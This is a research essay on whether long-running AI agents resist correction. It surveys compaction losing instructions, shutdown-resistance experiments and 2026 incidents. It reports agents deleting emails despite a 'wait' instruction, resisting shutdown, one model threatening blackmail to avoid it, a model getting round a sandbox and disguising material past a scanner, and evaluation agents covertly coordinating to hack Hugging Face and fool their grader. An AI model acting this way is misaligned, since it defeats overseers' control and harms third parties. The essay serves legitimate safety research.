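- **An agent that values carrying out its instructions during this hour.** If it values preventing a cancellation at *w*, its expected gain is 0.5*w* − 5. It resists whenever *w* is above 10, however many hours are left.

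The third agent is the hardest case for the short-horizon argument. It cares about nothing after its hour ends, but the next session reads the same line and has the same reason to resist. Seventy-two one-hour sessions can therefore protect the job as persistently as one agent that plans three days ahead.

The engineer's message is also an instruction, and a well-trained agent should let it override an unsigned line in a file. But the file may not show who wrote that line or why. For example, an engineer might ask the agent not to let a nightly clean-up script kill the job, and a later session might shorten this to "do not let the job be cancelled". Every session after that would read this as an order to resist even a person who tries to cancel the job, though nobody intended that.

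The first agent would be safe, but it would have no reason of its own to update the list for the next session. It might still do so if training had rewarded good notes. Otherwise the company would probably replace it with an agent that wrote useful notes, and one reason an agent might write them is that it cares what happens after the session.

There is some evidence that the end of a session affects behaviour. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early when it detected that its context limit was near. Anthropic added context resets to work around this, but cites the problem as an example of how assumptions about a model's limits can become outdated as models improve.

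### Goals that carry over

Researchers have studied how well agents keep to a goal over a long run, mostly to find out whether they drift from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the system prompt told the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but to maximise profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the first phase was over, buy low-emission stocks and sell the others.

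The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted towards profit afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were also worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones. The equivalent in the migration would be an agent that stops copying one customer's records when told to but doesn't delete the records it has already copied.

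To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the original instruction didn't explain it. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with random text, drift rose with the number of these replies. Agents seem to copy what they have been doing, although most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant.

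*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Emails and news stories urging the agents to abandon their goal had almost no effect on these models over 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Drift can therefore pass from one agent to another through the record of a run, at least if the second agent gets the full record. A short handover note might pass on less.

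Another of their tests comes closer to a correction. After the agent had spent 15 steps maximising profit, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on with the old goal, while the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched. The researchers didn't send the agent a message about the change, so the models that carried on may not have noticed it. The same problem could arise when an engineer edits an agent's instructions partway through a task without sending it a message.

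Making an agent less likely to drift from its goals doesn't always make it safer. Menon and colleagues point out that agents' inability to stick to goals over long runs currently limits the risk of deception, and that an agent that resists drift better may also be less corrigible.

### Corrections lost in the summary

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to look through her inbox and suggest emails to delete, but to wait for her go-ahead before acting. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model run commands on a user's computer. It started deleting emails without asking. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot in which she tells the agent to stop three times in three minutes while it keeps issuing commands. She had to run to her computer to stop it.

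Yue says that her real inbox, unlike the small one she had tested on, was big enough to trigger compaction, and that "it lost my original instruction". Nobody seems to have checked this independently. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent later told her, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That reply doesn't settle whether the instruction was lost, because her question had just repeated it, and a language model may agree with an accusation whether or not it has any record of the event. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages. The software may have held them until the model finished what it was doing.

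In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Yue's explanation with a similar task. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, an inbox and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to", and ran 100 sessions. The model deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted message asked it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The model deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

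Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary had left out the instruction and described the job as deleting promotional emails. A correction given after such a summary would conflict with its false description of the task.

Stronger models also lose instructions, though some lose far fewer than others. Salle and colleagues used a programming benchmark whose prompt contains three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two. Omitted rules did not return, because the model wrote each summary from the previous one. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted 2.73 rules on average and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51, although the summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints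 that should persist.

In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary left out 6% of the users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. If every later compaction carried the same risk, about 82% of the instructions about what to build would survive three compactions, but only about a quarter of those about what to leave alone. This is a rough guide, since an instruction that makes it into one summary may be more likely to make it into the next. They attribute the difference to the model writing down what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions. The goal and the finished work are also in files that the agent can read again, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

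As a result, an agent can remember its task but forget a correction. If the engineer tells the migration agent on Monday to leave one customer's records alone, the agent's memory on Wednesday will still include the list of remaining tables but may not include that exception.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) finds that compacting a conversation can lead models to break a rule, depending on where the rule is stored. Chen gave seven models a company rule, such as not emailing outsiders, and later asked them to break it. None did while the full conversation was in the window, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. In a smaller test, compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the system prompt, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was a memory entry. Corrections in the middle of a job usually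 come as user messages. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so ordinary rates may be lower. The models also kept most of their general safety habits, such as refusing to disclose a customer's social security number, because those habits come from training, not the conversation.

Agents can lose track of instructions even without compaction. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that models broke prohibitions more often as conversations grew longer, but kept following instructions to include something. It attributes this mainly to the growing amount of text competing for the model's attention. Arike and colleagues found little effect of distance alone, but they measured whether agents kept to an overall goal, which may be easier to remember than a specific prohibition such as a ban on bullet points.

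OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is mainly about a model that kept trying to get around restrictions. It also reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that the model stayed aligned for longer after OpenAI trained it to remember them better. The company gives no figures and doesn't describe the training, so the size of the effect is unclear. But the result suggests that some misbehaviour on long runs comes from forgetting instructions and doesn't require a motive to resist correction.

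The short-horizon argument doesn't rule out such cases, or the case of an agent that restarts its work after mistaking a halt for a crash. But forgetting doesn't explain all of the cheating in Salle and colleagues' experiments, because the agents started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also have little incentive to include that rule in the summary, in which case the cheating would cause the forgetting.

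### What a reset takes away

Without persistent memory, an agent that is reset loses at most its current session. After 30 hours of work, the migration agent's persistent notes may record which tables are finished, which invoices use the old date format and which repairs have already failed. If someone deletes the notes, the agent has to find all this out again in its next session, or may damage records by copying them twice. An agent that cares about finishing the job therefore has a reason to protect its notes.

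But the same notes make an ordinary halt less of a setback, since another session can resume the work later. In the earlier finished-job example, the agent did better by complying if the chance that the company would resume the work was above 37.5%. If that chance is 60% with the notes and 20% without them, the agent complies when the engineer keeps the notes and resists when the engineer tries to delete them. Persistent memory could therefore make agents more willing to be paused, but also more likely to resist having their memory deleted.

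No published experiment seems to have varied an agent's memory and measured whether the agent resists shutdown or deletion. The goal-drift studies show that a goal can persist through an agent's records, but not that the agent will defend those records. A useful test would give agents the same job with and without notes, then compare their responses to a pause and to a wipe.

Memory also makes it easier to leave a reset unfinished. An engineer who starts a new session may expect a clean start, but Claude Code reloads the saved notes. Helper agents can also keep their own notes, and in Claude Code they keep running through a compaction. If the old plan remains in any of these notes or in a running helper agent, the agent may resume it in the next session without intending to undo the reset.

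### Correcting the record

Persistent memory also gives people something new to correct. Anyone with access to the memory file can delete a goal written in it, which nobody can do with a single goal in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the engineer changes the note in the thought experiment to "Finish the migration, but stop if anyone on the team asks," each later session will start from the new version. People can also read the file to see what the agent was trying to do, which is much harder when the goal exists only in the weights.

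Such edits can work very well. When Chen's software put the rule back after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero. Wang and colleagues built a tool that stores users' constraints separately from the summary. It kept more than 90% of the constraints, while the ordinary summarising methods they tested kept 17% on average.

To correct the record, someone first has to find all of it. *Bad Memory* (2026) distinguishes files in the user's workspace, which anyone can read, from memory inside the agent's software, which the user can't see. Asking the agent what it remembers isn't a reliable check either. *Memory, Know Your PLACE* (2026) notes that an agent may answer correctly from the current conversation while an obsolete entry is still active in its stored memory.

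People also have to read the notes before the agent acts on them. Claude Code loads up to 25 kilobytes of its own notes into each session, or roughly 4,000 English words. Someone might read that once a day, but is unlikely to read it every hour for three days. Software could help by highlighting new lines, especially any that mention stopping, permissions or the people in charge.

The agent then has to follow the edited version. Anthropic warns that Claude treats its instruction files and notes as "context, not enforced configuration", so a line in a file can influence the agent but can't block a command. The experiment with rewritten system prompts suggests that an edit is most likely to fail when the agent's context window still contains a long record of pursuing the old goal. Starting a new session after the edit removes that record.

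Finally, the correction has to be stored somewhere the agent doesn't rewrite. If the engineer puts the exception for one customer in the agent's notes, the agent may shorten or delete it when it next updates them, perhaps only to save space. An instruction file the agent can read but not change avoids this problem. The notes about what the agent has done are harder to protect, because the agent has to write them and could leave out something it has a reason to hide.

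## Tests that interrupt agents in the middle of a task

The simplest way to test whether an agent's incentive to resist correction affects its behaviour is to tell the agent to stop while it still has work to do. Researchers have run several of these tests since 2025. Most use short tasks, so they provide more evidence about whether agents resist at all than about how longer tasks affect resistance.

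### Maths problems and a shutdown script

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave models a list of maths problems in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could type commands. The models ran the same command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running it again would start a script that shuts the machine down. A model could run the command anyway and lose the rest of the task, or first interfere with the script, for example by rewriting it. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems.

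Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable of the thirteen models tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. He doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had given the models a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

Explicit instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if this interfered with their task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

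According to BlueDot, which published a small replication of the test, the original study found more resistance when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than in the user's prompt. This may be why Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, cites resistance rates of up to 97% for models explicitly given that instruction.

These models had only a few maths problems left, so resistance doesn't require a long task. Interfering took one or two commands, and a model that tried and failed was no worse off than if it had complied. Resistance therefore had almost none of the immediate downside that the short-horizon argument relies on.

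### Whether the instructions were ambiguous

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the models were unsure whether solving the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more, since the user had asked for both and they couldn't do both. The team repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure that counted anything except immediately running the command as non-compliance. The model complied 7% of the time with no advance instruction about shutdown, 84% of the time when told to allow it, and in all 1,000 runs when told clearly that shutdown came first. Its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its answers.

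The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. All three models still complied when the team added that the machine would be wiped and that a newer model would replace them. In BlueDot's replication, o4-mini resisted in 15 of 100 runs with the original prompt, compared with 23.4% of runs in the original study. It resisted in none of 100 runs with prompts like DeepMind's, though that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

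One of the study's authors replied that the two teams mostly agree. The authors never claimed that the models wanted to survive, and they also attribute the behaviour largely to a drive to complete the task. But they had tried instructing the models to prioritise shutdown over everything else, and this didn't eliminate resistance in every model. The author added that such tests prove only that a behaviour can occur, and that nobody yet knows how to get from that to explaining why it occurs.

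Researchers still disagree about what the result means. A critic of DeepMind's interpretation argued that a model that interferes with a shutdown to finish its task is behaving exactly as the instrumental argument predicts, even if a clear enough instruction can override it. On this view, a prompt can forbid one way of protecting the task, but nobody can list every way. The opposing view is that a goal from a prompt is much less worrying than one the model brings to every job, because people can add limits to a prompt.

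The dispute matters less than it seems when an agent is stopped in the middle of a job, because even a goal that comes only from a prompt, such as finishing the billing migration, can give the agent a reason to resist. DeepMind's results suggest that the company should tell the agent clearly in advance that an order to stop takes priority over finishing. On a long run, that instruction also has to remain in the agent's context after compaction.

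Thorstad also points out that Schlatter and colleagues tested a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that the resistance that persisted despite instructions came mostly from Grok 4. He therefore thinks the study is weak evidence about whether future systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. Those are good reasons not to generalise from the exact rates, but a company that runs an agent also needs to know about failures much smaller than a catastrophe.

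### Stop requests in recorded runs

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) turned existing records of agents' work into shutdown tests to find out how agents respond in a wider range of tasks. Their team includes Thornley, whose theorems concern the same problem. They cut off the record of a run at some point, insert a request to stop, and give it to a model as if the model had done the work itself. They then see what the model does next.

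The model can agree to stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or check who sent the request. The check uses a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model's instructions identify the trusted operator's key, and the test software reports whether the signature matches. Checking is optional, and a model that checks still has to decide whether to stop. Postponing, refusing and trying to continue the task all count as non-compliance. The software never carries out the task commands.

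The records came from three sources: SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software projects; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Seven models were each tested on 50 tasks or sessions from each source, with six versions of the request at each of ten sampled positions, for a planned total of 63,000 tests. The table shows the non-compliance rates.

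| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

Grok 4.6 almost always complied, although the older Grok 4 had resisted more than any other model in the maths test. The two tests are too different to show that xAI fixed the problem, but high resistance in one model is evidently a poor predictor of how its successors will behave.

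The table makes the models look slightly more obedient than they were. Biyani and colleagues used a separate category for replies that neither agreed to stop nor attempted more work, perhaps because they were empty or badly formatted. On Terminal-Bench, 6% of replies fell into this category, so the models agreed to stop in only about 90% of tests. Qwen agreed to stop in 74%.

The tests also look artificial. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 that the same two models gave a separate set of real conversations. The Terminal-Bench tests were the most recognisable but had the highest rate of non-compliance, even though a model that recognised a test might behave better than usual.

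### When the agent can't check the sender

In a smaller set of runs, the same requests arrived as ordinary text, with no trusted operator and no signature. Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 47.5% for Qwen, 29.1% for Kimi and 23.0% for Claude Fable 5, which had always complied on that benchmark when it could verify where the requests came from.

Part of the increase comes from a change in scoring, because in these runs every reply that didn't agree to stop counted as non-compliance. With the earlier runs scored the same way, Qwen's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench rises from about 26% with the signature check to 47.5% without it, Kimi's from 6% to 29%, and Fable 5's from 6% to 23%. DeepSeek's rate falls from about 29% to 7%, perhaps because it had trouble with the more complicated procedure.

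An agent can also be too willing to stop. If it obeys every stop request it reads, anyone who can edit a file it uses can halt its work, so some reluctance to obey unverified messages is desirable. Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding stop requests in files and query results that the agent read during its task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never did.

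The same difficulty probably affects Munirathinam's tests, in which an agent checks the health of a server and a halt notice appears after its first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, didn't stop in any of 40 runs. They never mentioned the notice when it was at the end of a command's output, and when it arrived as a message in the conversation, they always mentioned it but only after finishing the remaining commands. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, even though the notice was in the command output.

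Munirathinam also tested a notice that asked agents to leave before they had started work. Comparing it with the mid-task notice doesn't isolate the effect of unfinished work, because the two notices had different wording and gave different reasons. GPT-4o-mini always obeyed the early notice, which suggests that having a job under way made the difference for that model. Gemini 2.5 Flash left in 11 of 20 runs, fewer than the 16 in which it stopped midway.

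### The reasons agents gave

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort non-compliant responses by the reason the agent gave. The table covers the runs with signature checks.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
| The task comes first | 12% | 22% | 26% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14% | 5% | 8% |
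| Agrees to stop, but chooses "postpone" | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| No reason | 52% | 24% | 9% |
| Other | 12% | 10% | 18% |

These reasons have different implications for an operator. An agent that postpones a shutdown to submit a nearly finished job causes a short delay, which an engineer might well have allowed. In one case, Kimi confirmed that the request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". This behaviour becomes dangerous if the last step is harmful, such as deleting the old billing database.

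An agent that doubts the sender may be willing to obey the right person. Reliable proof of who is asking can fix this, but only if the agent checks it. Most of the suspicious responses on Terminal-Bench came from Qwen, and few of them followed a signature check. Qwen failed to comply in 1.8% of the Terminal-Bench tests where it had confirmed the signature and 28.7% of those where it hadn't. Since Qwen chose when to check, the gap doesn't prove that checking made it more obedient.

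The instrumental argument predicts that agents will defend their goals. The category closest to this behaviour is "the task comes first", which covers agents that acknowledged the order and knowingly put their assignment above it. These responses made up about 0.1% of all tests on SWE-bench, 0.3% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on Terminal-Bench. The true rate of goal defence could be higher, because many agents carried on without giving a reason. It could also be lower, since an agent may put its task first because it thinks the original instruction has more authority, not because it values the result.

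On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the software had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. Some of these agents may have picked the wrong command. When the request was a plain order to stop, the agent agreed to stop but chose "postpone" in nearly half of the non-compliant responses with a labelled reason.

In one version of the request, the agent learns that the team has cancelled the task and won't use its changes, so finishing would achieve nothing. This version had the lowest rate of non-compliance on all three sources, at 0.5% on SWE-bench, 1.1% on Terminal-Bench and 0.3% on SWE-chat. The version with a scheduled shutdown, which gives the agent no information about the value of the work, had rates of 1.0%, 6.4% and 1.2%. This difference is consistent with agents caring about the finished job, but also with agents only following instructions,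 because cancelling a task withdraws the instruction to do it.

### Early and late interruptions

Based on the earlier worked examples, agents that value their remaining hours of work should resist most at the start of a job, while agents that value the finished job should resist at least as much near the end as at the start. Biyani and colleagues' results offer a first comparison, showing non-compliance by the interruption's position in the task, pooled across all seven models.

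| Runs | First tenth | Just past halfway (50% to 60%) | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, signature check available | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench, no signature check | 2.3% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Terminal-Bench, signature check available | 4.0% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, no signature check | 14.8% | 16.9% | 22.9% |

SWE-chat has wider position ranges, and its rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.5% throughout.

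The rise in noncompliance on SWE-bench is weak support for the finished-job prediction. With the signature check, the rise is only 18 responses, from about 7 to 25 in 2,100, and 13 of them came from DeepSeek. Agents did claim to be nearly finished more often towards the end, but most of the additional noncompliant responses gave no reason, so the agents' explanations don't show why they became less compliant.

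On Terminal-Bench, much of the pattern comes from how often Qwen treated the sender as suspicious. With the signature check available, Qwen's non-compliance rate fell from 21.6% in the first tenth of the task to 2.9% in the last, mainly because it called the request suspicious less often. Without the check, the rate rose from 35.5% to 60%, so the direction of the change depended on whether Qwen could check the signature. When suspicious responses from all models are excluded, non-compliance rises from 1.1% at the start to about 3.5% just past halfway, then falls to 1.6%. Neither prediction matches this rise and fall.

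The flat rate on SWE-chat fits the simplest finished-job example, but it also fits agents that don't weigh gains against costs at all.

These results are also inconclusive for more basic reasons. Position measures how far through the recorded messages the request arrives, not how much time has passed or how much work is left. An agent 90% of the way through its messages could still have the hardest part ahead of it, or it could have finished and be checking its answer. An agent interrupted late also has a longer history in its context. On SWE-chat, later interruptions looked less like tests to the judges, and a model could respond differently to a request that looks less like a test.

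None of the tasks is known to have lasted for days. The SWE-chat sessions contained 8 to 60 tool calls, far fewer than the 2,000 commands in the imagined billing migration. In the earlier example with a penalty of 10, an agent that valued its remaining hours would have complied throughout a job this short, so researchers could learn almost nothing about a three-day run by comparing the agent's behavior in the first and last minutes.

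### Attempts to prevent the request

A test that starts when the stop request arrives can't detect an agent that has kept people from sending one. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would look fully compliant. A three-day job gives an agent much more time for this than a recorded session does. For example, the migration agent could leave a worrying error out of Monday's progress report, or warn on Tuesday that any interruption would corrupt the invoices.

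Some experiments let models act before the shutdown. In a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, a Claude 4 model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) questions what the study measured. The models could preserve their goal only through harmful action, and they sometimes reasoned about the company's interests rather than their own survival. The review also notes that both self-preservation studies it covers put models in an immediate crisis, and neither tested long-term preventive behavior, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources.

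Other work from 2026 is less directly about stopping an agent mid-task. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions tests of how models judge software replacements when their roles are swapped, and of whether models act to preserve another model. In its own experiment, a very small model chooses between "keep" and "stop" in invented scenarios, and the paper explicitly doesn't treat "keep" as proof of a motive.

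### The missing experiment

No study seems to have varied only the length of a task, or only the amount of work left, and then measured resistance to correction. The closest is DeepMind's follow-up, in which models always complied when asked to shut down after finishing the maths problems. But this only compares some work left with none, and models would comply under both predictions when none is left, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

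Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted longer tasks with changes to the request instead of orders to stop, in *When Users Change Their Mind*. They recorded how many actions an agent needed for a job on a simulated website, then repeated the run and sent a new message 60% of the way through. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed the revised task within 30 further actions about 55% of the time. The failures could come from limited ability or from attachment to the old request, so the result doesn't measure resistance. They also ran agents that never received the new message, which shows how often an agent would have satisfied the revised request anyway.

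To isolate the effect of the amount of work left, researchers could use a job made of many similar pieces, such as copying and checking tables of invoices. Every agent would see the same record of 50 finished tables. Only the number of remaining tables would differ, with enough for one, eight, 40 or 120 more hours of work. Each agent would then receive the same signed stop request. Agents that value each remaining hour should resist more as the list gets longer, whereas agents that value the finished job should resist equally often or less.

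The experiment has to vary the value of finishing separately, since a flat line alone would be ambiguous. In half of the tests, each copied table would be useful immediately, while in the other half the company would benefit only when every table was done. The experiment could also vary whether the company promises to resume the work from a saved copy. That promise should make agents that care about the finished job more willing to stop.

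To address the dispute over ambiguity, researchers would clearly instruct one group of agents that stopping takes priority and leave that instruction out for a comparison group. To detect attempts to prevent a stop, they would tell the agent early in some runs that a manager will decide at a set time whether to halt the job, and let the agent write the report the manager relies on. They could then check that report for omissions and false claims.

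Such a test needs many runs if resistance is rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the 5% significance level, it would need about 2,300 independent runs in each group. If the rate rose from 15% to 25%, as it might with less obedient models, about 250 would be enough. Replayed records make either number practical, but an agent may not treat a figure in a job list as 120 hours of real work. Checking that would require live runs, and 2,300 three-day migrations would keep 100 agents busy for 69 days.

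## What long-running agents did when they met a restriction

Shutdown experiments mostly interrupt short tasks with a clear order to stop. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, by contrast, the agents ran for hours or days. They usually met a rule or a technical barrier, and nobody was telling them to stop. When judging whether these agents resisted correction, it helps to distinguish that from evading a restriction.

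A restriction is a limit already in place when the agent reaches it. Suppose the migration agent has no permission to open the payroll database but finds a way in because some invoices mention staff. It has evaded a restriction. If an engineer notices and closes that route, and the agent gets back in with a password it saved earlier, it has resisted a correction. The engineer can still step in and fix the problem after an evasion, but this may not work if the agent also resists correction.

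### An hour spent getting past a barrier

In July 2026, OpenAI described how an internal model built to work alone for very long periods evaded a restriction. In a test, the model found a significant improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which ask people to submit results publicly on GitHub. When its sandbox blocked the upload, the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result. Earlier models had given up at this step.

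Nobody tried to stop the model during that hour, so it had no correction to resist. It seems to have been trying to finish the submission. Since the two sets of instructions conflicted, it could have made an honest mistake about where to post. But the blocked upload should have made it reconsider, and instead it treated the block as another problem to solve.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission and met no resistance, but other participants had already read it, so the result did not stay private. Six later record entries cite the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

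In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the servers that ran the evaluation. When an automatic scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised the blocked material and got past the scanner. It told the user what it was doing and why, which an agent that wanted to escape human control probably wouldn't have done. But this openness helps only if someone reads the agent's comments in time, and people give agents long tasks partly to avoid having to read along.

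OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from these failures. It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, partly by improving its memory for instructions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user decides whether to continue. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine if it hadn't timed out.

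OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks, though it gave no figures. It doesn't describe the model resisting the pause, but this is only weak evidence of corrigibility because OpenAI could cut off access without the model's cooperation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, it found evidence that agents in its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

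The evaluation was ExploitGym, in which an agent tries to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. They were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that many ran for several days.

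About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

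Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the incident's causes, since the agents rarely gave up.

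Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be graded, so that they could fool the grader. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also check how they got the flag. Early reports had instead described the attack as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models may not have considered it cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

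Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. For about 60 of them, the main motive was to understand or reach the grader, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check their method, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

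Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One decided to continue after reasoning, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, however, more than 90% took part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that did so.

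### What happened when people stepped in

People acted, or decided not to, at several points before and after the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What people did | What agents did next |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it | Kept using the shared service until their traffic made it unavailable on 4 July |
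| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations | Reached the internet by another route and started a new message board by 8 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out | Some waited or reported the loss on the board, while others worked on breaking into OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 to 25 July | OpenAI stopped the evaluations, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and shut down the main model | OpenAI describes no resistance |

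The June decision is one of several missed warning signs in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). For most of this period, the agents didn't need to resist a halt because nobody ordered one. OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity that led to the shutdown until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Because detection was so slow, the agents faced little of the immediate risk that the short-horizon argument relies on.

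Agents came closest to defeating a correction after the clean-up in early July. OpenAI had blocked one route to wider access, and agents soon found another. But these were new agents, launched after the clean-up, and the one that started the main new board didn't know about earlier boards. OpenAI had also trained the model during the weeks when the first board existed, so its agents may have learned the habit then. Their behaviour still counts as resistance, which doesn't require a motive, because it partly undid what OpenAI had done, but it isn't evidence that they meant to defeat a correction.

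The lockout on 13 July is more informative, since some agents were still running and noticed it. One found that its access had expired, considered making a new credential and decided to wait. Another thought the service was overloaded and also waited. A third told the board that this line of work was dead. These reactions are mild for agents that had spent days breaking into systems, but there are only three examples, and at least one agent doesn't seem to have realised that people had shut it out.

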